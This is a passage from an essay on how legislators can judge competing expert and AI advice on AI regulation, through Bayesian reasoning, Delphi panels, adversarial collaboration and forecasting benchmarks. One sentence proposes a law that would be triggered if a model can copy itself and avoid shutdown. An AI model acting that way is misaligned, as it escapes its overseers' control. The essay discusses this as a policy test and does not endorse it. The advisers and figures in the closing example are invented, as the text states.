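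There are arguments against the self-interested explanation. In 2024 a think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that AI companies weren't using regulation to keep rivals out, because their products weren't yet commercially successful. That argument is out of date, since Karpf reports that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row. An economist told them that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That is still a fair point about the leading companies, but not the smaller ones that Sacks says the bill would eventually cover. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have more often exploited existing rules than sought new ones, and that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, might capture an AI regulator too.

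Anthropic's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of its motives. If, for example, 90% of sincere companies in its position and 60% of purely self-interested ones would support such rules, a sincere company is only 1.5 times as likely to support them. Its response to an amendment exempting small companies would be more informative. If 80% of sincere companies and 20% of self-interested ones would accept the amendment, a sincere company is four times as likely to accept it. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so legislators should also compare what a company says in both settings.

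Sacks's accusation is just as hard to interpret. Someone who invests in start-ups may gain if the bill fails, but someone who sincerely wants more competition would also object to it. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a LessWrong post, describes how industry can complain of "regulatory capture" to prevent regulation. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, Anthropic's proposals can't yet be capture, because Congress hasn't adopted them. But the lack of a federal law is already an outcome, and it would be capture if it harms the public and industry lobbying caused it, both of which are disputed.

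A legislator can judge much of the plan without knowing anyone's motives. Sacks's complaint about the threshold, for example, is partly arithmetic. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years, and more small companies will cross a fixed threshold. Congress could raise the threshold over time or exempt companies below a certain revenue. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, accepts that AI needs regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Legislators could follow that advice and still adopt outside testing, if people with nothing to gain from it also think it would work.

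### Telling capture from good advice

A government that follows famous advisers may be right to do so. The table compares what an outsider would expect to see if the government followed them because they were famous with what the outsider would expect if it followed them because their advice was good.

| Where to look | If fame steers policy | If famous people give good advice | Evidence so far |
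|---|---|---|---|
| Who testifies | The same famous people, whatever the subject | People whose experience fits the subject | Famous people on AI in general, specialists on election fakes |
| What lesser-known experts think | They often disagree with the famous | They mostly agree | AI experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts of major harm from AI, but these weren't policy advice |
| What happens when a famous adviser changes position | Policy changes too | Policy changes if the new reasons are good | Altman's position and American policy both shifted by 2025, but the government had also changed |
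| What happens when famous advisers ask for something officials dislike | Officials give way | Officials give way if the reasons are good | American leaders refused to slow AI down in September 2026 |

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted a marked shift in Altman's stance at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where he and three other company leaders urged a hands-off approach. A new president who favoured that approach had already taken office, so Altman may have been following policy instead of shaping it.

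The refusal in September 2026 is the clearest evidence against the idea that the best-known advisers control American policy. It doesn't show that officials judge advice well, since they may have ignored a sound warning. The best-known advisers could also still capture policy elsewhere. One famous person could sway a small government office with few experts of its own much more easily than Congress, where famous people argue on both sides.

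Internal government records would be more conclusive about whether famous advisers shape policy. If a dated draft shows that officials had settled on a policy before they met a famous adviser, the adviser can't have caused it. If the draft changed after the meeting, reviewers who don't know whose idea the change was could judge whether it was an improvement. Lists of rejected candidates would also help. Comparing the people the UN chose for its AI panel with equally qualified applicants it turned down could show how much fame counted.

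## Getting good advice without betting on one adviser

A policymaker who relies on a single adviser, famous or not, takes on all of that adviser's mistakes. Choosing the adviser more carefully may not help much. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices should stop trying to work out which expert is right.

### Levy's case against choosing

The argument has four steps:

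1. Novices can't settle a technical dispute by weighing the evidence, because they lack the training.
2. When apparent experts go on disagreeing, it also takes expertise to apply Goldman's five kinds of evidence about them.
3. A novice who applies them anyway resembles a virologist who pronounces on whether lockdowns were worth their economic cost. Philosophers call this "epistemic trespassing", and treat it as a reason to distrust the resulting judgement.
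4. A novice's verdict on the experts therefore deserves no more trust than the virologist's.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Climate contrarians, for example, often accept that most scientists disagree with them but blame groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how much scientists should rely on one another, which varies between fields. Researchers on both sides of most disputes also have grants or prestige at stake. Even track records can be hard to interpret. Researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered death rates, although deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count. Levy adds that when a cue is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

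Levy accepts that people often learn the truth by using these cues, but he thinks the cues only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, while someone who trusts other institutions can check credentials just as carefully and reach the opposite view. Levy would rather change the conditions in which people choose. When trade spread beyond people who knew one another, societies developed regulations, trade associations and stock exchanges to vouch for goods and credit. Levy wants something similar to make genuine experts more prominent than charlatans, though he admits that whoever ran it would be tempted to abuse the power. Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield objected that his approach requires uncritical deference to apparent experts. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replied that they had badly mischaracterised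 it.

A policymaker can reply to Levy that a cue doesn't have to be conclusive to be useful. It helps if it doubles the odds that an adviser is reliable. Levy concedes in a footnote that judging between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, since a novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. His point about easy cues also fits old disputes, such as the one over climate change, better than new ones. Most AI advisers have never answered sealed test questions, so their results would be new evidence, and a policymaker can score them by counting correct answers. She still has to trust whoever wrote the questions, as Levy says, but a list of questions and answers is much easier to audit than a theory about how future machines will behave.

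This reply doesn't work for predictions of catastrophe over decades, because nobody has measured how well any cue identifies reliable advisers on that question. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that outsiders should suspend judgement when specialists in the same field disagree about the facts. When people in different fields disagree, they are often answering different questions. In 2021, for example, Britain's vaccination committee recommended against COVID-19 vaccines for 12- to 15-year-olds because it was uncertain about their safety. The government authorised them anyway, after also considering children's mental health and disrupted schooling.

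A legislator who suspends belief about AI catastrophe still has to make a decision, because rejecting a bill leaves the existing law in force. She can act on a probability without believing any one adviser. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* makes a similar distinction between relying on experts and believing something on their authority. She can also ask for procedures that use several experts without requiring her to choose one of them.

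### Collecting judgements in private

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting private judgements from several experts and combining them. A typical version works like this:

1. An organiser writes questions with definite answers and decides how to combine the experts' estimates.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organiser shows everyone the full range of estimates and the reasons, without names.
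4. Each expert answers again in private, and may change as much or as little as she likes.
5. The organiser combines the second set of estimates and publishes their range too.

Because the first answers are private, nobody can start an information cascade by speaking first. Removing names keeps a prizewinner's argument from succeeding on reputation. The second round lets experts correct misunderstandings, such as one person counting near misses as "incidents" when the others did not. Combining the estimates usually improves accuracy, but it can't remove mistakes that all the experts share.

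The organiser should decide how to combine the experts' estimates before seeing them. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 40%. The median is 3% and the mean is 11%. If the most worried expert had said 90%, the median would still be 3%, but the mean would be 21%. Both methods are defensible, so an organiser who has already seen the estimates could choose whichever method gives the answer they prefer.

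*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round study of this kind, known as a Delphi study, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers found experts through a database of authors and conference attendees, nominations by participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. In total, 272 experts took part and 214 finished all three rounds. The experts rated 24 risks, but for most questions each rated only those they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

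The experts agreed most about who is exposed to the risks and who should deal with them. They considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% chose the median. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

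The panel's members disagreed much more about the chance of catastrophe. On average, they estimated at least a 10% chance by 2030 for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, or about 12% if they took "pragmatic" precautions.

These figures depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe, which included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The financial threshold works out to only $100,000 for each death in the first threshold. Forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The panel's figures for separate risks also can't simply be combined. If 18 unrelated risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but the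 researchers warn against reading the results this way because the risks are probably related and they didn't ask about the total. A minister would probably want that total more than any other figure, so researchers should ask future panels for it.

The choice of panel also limits what we can conclude from the estimates. Its members specialise in AI risk but have no known forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. They also rated the risks closest to their own work. About 79% came from Europe or North America. The researchers left "pragmatic" precautions vague, so experts may have imagined quite different laws. The study is therefore better evidence of whom these specialists hold responsible than of how likely a catastrophe is.

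The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews published research instead of polling experts. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. AI research often appears long before journals review it, so the writers didn't require peer review. They considered whether a source was original and influential, and whether it openly discussed its methods, limitations and opposing views. A drawback of considering influence is that well-known authors gain it more easily.

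The report separates risks that already cause harm, such as scams, from those with only partial evidence, such as loss of control over AI. It records that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it less likely but serious enough to deserve attention. A novice can learn from this that experts disagree, but not how many hold each position. The contributors could add the numbers by voting in private, as in a Delphi study.

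### Opponents who name their tests in advance

Experts who remain divided can still agree on what would show who is right. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe adversarial collaboration as a process in which opposing scientists design decisive tests together. Each side says in advance which findings would change its mind, and ideally by how much.

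The Forecasting Research Institute gives a numerical example from its 2023 project with people who were concerned about AI and sceptics. Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. She names an event with a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because her current estimate equals the weighted average of the two later ones:

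0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

An official can use this rule to question any adviser. If an adviser says that her estimate will rise whatever the result of a test, she should raise it now or admit that the test is uninformative.

The project hardly changed anyone's mind, but probably not for lack of effort. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups started from different assumptions. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

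The groups also disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 40% and 30% respectively.

Some sceptics also wanted action. One wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI disaster. That was one person's opinion, and the sceptics' median estimate was far below 1%, but it shows that a legislator should ask both sides which measures they agree on before trying to settle their dispute. She should also know that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, paid for the project and that its staff helped find the concerned participants.

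Adversarial collaborations in other fields seldom lead participants to switch sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% of scholars said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Many in the last group thought the work had shown when each theory holds.

Legislators can still use tests that opponents have agreed on. A law could impose stricter rules if a named laboratory finds that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown without help, and expire after five years if no laboratory does. Both sides might vote for it, since each expects the evidence to favour them. They would need to agree on the laboratory and the test before anyone knew the result.

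### Science offices in legislatures

Few legislators have the staff to run such procedures themselves, but a permanent scientific office could run them on their behalf. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995 by withdrawing its funding. A board with equal numbers from each party oversaw the office, which usually set out policy options instead of recommending one. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short briefings that outside experts review. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team.

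The evidence that these offices improve laws is mostly case histories and praise from their users. The effect of closing the American office is hard to isolate because the new House majority also cut committee staff by about a third that year. Any change in the quality of laws could have come from the closure, the staff cuts, or the change of majority itself. A legislature could get better evidence by briefing a random half of its members and later asking all of them factual questions about the subject, although this would measure what members know and not how they vote.

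Unlike a committee that calls witnesses for a single hearing, a permanent office can record each adviser's predictions, check them years later and keep its test questions secret. But if members hear only from the office, they are again betting on one adviser, so the office should publish its sources and the experts' disagreements.

### AI systems as forecasters and advisers

Such an office could also consult AI systems, which now forecast many short-term events about as well as leading human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. On a yes-or-no question, the programs' score is

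score = 100 × ln(programs' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both are the probabilities given to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. According to Wilson, the programs' average score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. At −0.26 the difference is negligible.

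According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the programs couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. This makes the comparison more convincing than the one on ForecastBench, where AI systems can see market prices. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench.

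The best individuals in the summer contest were still human, with professionals in the top four places. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. A program's rank also depends on whom it competes with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one program came 33rd out of 1,130 in a Metaculus tournament that spring, but also 33rd out of the 54 forecasters who had answered most of the questions.

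Policymakers usually ask harder questions than these, such as what will happen if they pass a law. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

A correct forecast of what will happen if a law passes may not show what the law would do. A forecaster might rightly expect more AI accidents if a safety bill passes, because legislators are more likely to pass one when AI is becoming dangerous. That wouldn't mean the bill causes accidents. Researchers are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study whether AI can tell correlation from causation. They can replay the game from the same point with a single change.

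Long-run forecasts are even harder to test. The questions in Metaculus' spring contest all had answers within about five months, so the results are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast 2050. AI systems have also made the same errors as people about AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

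AI forecasts are still cheap enough to use as a check on human advisers. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts by experts, an online community and three AI companies' systems side by side, with the systems' reasons. A legislative office could do the same before a hearing and ask witnesses to explain large differences. It shouldn't count several AI forecasts as independent, since the systems may use the same news reports or market prices. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, quotes one system's statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" when forecasting an interest-rate decision.

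Officials who use AI to look up facts also need to know how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. This rate, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures, varies widely between models. Suppose two models each answer 70 of an office's 100 questions correctly. If one answers 60% of the remaining 30 wrongly and declines the rest, it gives 18 wrong answers. If the other answers only 10% of them wrongly, it gives three. An office can test a model for this by asking it about reports that don't exist.

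### Three advisers and one bill

Suppose a legislator must vote on a bill that would make companies submit their most advanced AI models to outside testers before release. She thinks the bill is worth passing if there is at least a 60% chance that the testers will catch dangerous faults that companies miss. The draft gives testers access only to the model as the public will use it. An amendment would give them full access, including to the model without its safeguards. Before hearing any advice, she thinks the testers have a 50% chance of catching such faults under either version of the bill. The advisers and all the figures are invented.

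- Adeyemi, a famous professor, says that testing will work with or without the amendment. She has a prestigious chair, a prize and a seat on an international panel.
- Brandt, who runs testing at an AI company, says that it will fail either way.
- Castillo, a little-known government tester, says that it will work only with the amendment. She has published a dated list of findings that proved correct.

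The legislator first estimates how likely each adviser is to be reliable, starting from even odds. She assumes that 45% of reliable advisers and 30% of unreliable ones have high honours, so having them gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Adeyemi's three honours all came from one discovery, so they count once. Castillo has none, which counts slightly against her because the ratio for lacking honours is 55 ÷ 70, or about 0.79.

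| Adviser | Cues and their ratios | Combined ratio | Chance of being reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | High honours (1.5) | 1.5 | 60% |
| Brandt | Years of testing models (3), salary at stake (0.4) | 1.2 | 55% |
| Castillo | Correct published findings (4), no honours (0.79) | 3.1 | 76% |

Next, she works out how much each opinion should count. Suppose reliable advisers are right about such questions 80% of the time, and unreliable ones 50%. Castillo then has about a 73% chance of being right and a 27% chance of being wrong, which gives her opinion a ratio of about 2.67. The same calculation gives 2.13 for Adeyemi and 1.97 for Brandt.

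If the three opinions are independent, the legislator multiplies the ratios of those who say a version will work and divides by the ratios of those who say it won't:

- With the amendment, 2.13 × 2.67 ÷ 1.97 = 2.9, a 74% chance of working.
- Without it, 2.13 ÷ (1.97 × 2.67) = 0.4, a 29% chance.

The legislator's staff find that Adeyemi has done no tests of her own and relies entirely on Castillo's published results, so her opinion adds almost nothing. The amended bill had looked worth passing, but without her opinion its chance of working falls to 58%, just below the legislator's threshold. The original draft's chance falls to 16%. Counting Adeyemi's honours three times would have raised the 74% only to 79%, so in this case counting Castillo's results twice is the more serious mistake.

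The result is also sensitive to her guesses about Brandt. If she ignored his opinion, the amended bill would have a 73% chance of working. Before voting, she should look for a question whose answer could move her estimate well away from 60%. The table shows how likely the amended bill is to work given each possible answer.

| Question | Favourable answer | Unfavourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has Adeyemi won any other honours? | 58% | 58% |
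| Does Castillo pass a sealed test? | 64% | 47% |
| Have outside testers with full access found dangerous faults that Brandt's company missed? | 92% | 23% |

The second row assumes that 80% of reliable advisers and 20% of unreliable ones pass the test. Even if the legislator knew for certain that Castillo was reliable, the chance would rise only to 67%, because reliable advisers are sometimes wrong. The last row assumes that the company's records would contain such a case 80% of the time if full-access testing works, and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

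The last question is by far the most informative because it is about the testing itself rather than the advisers. She trusts Brandt's judgement least, but he can answer this question from his company's records. She should ask to see those records, with a penalty for false statements. A refusal would be some evidence for the amended bill, since a company whose outside testers had found nothing would have good reason to show her the records.
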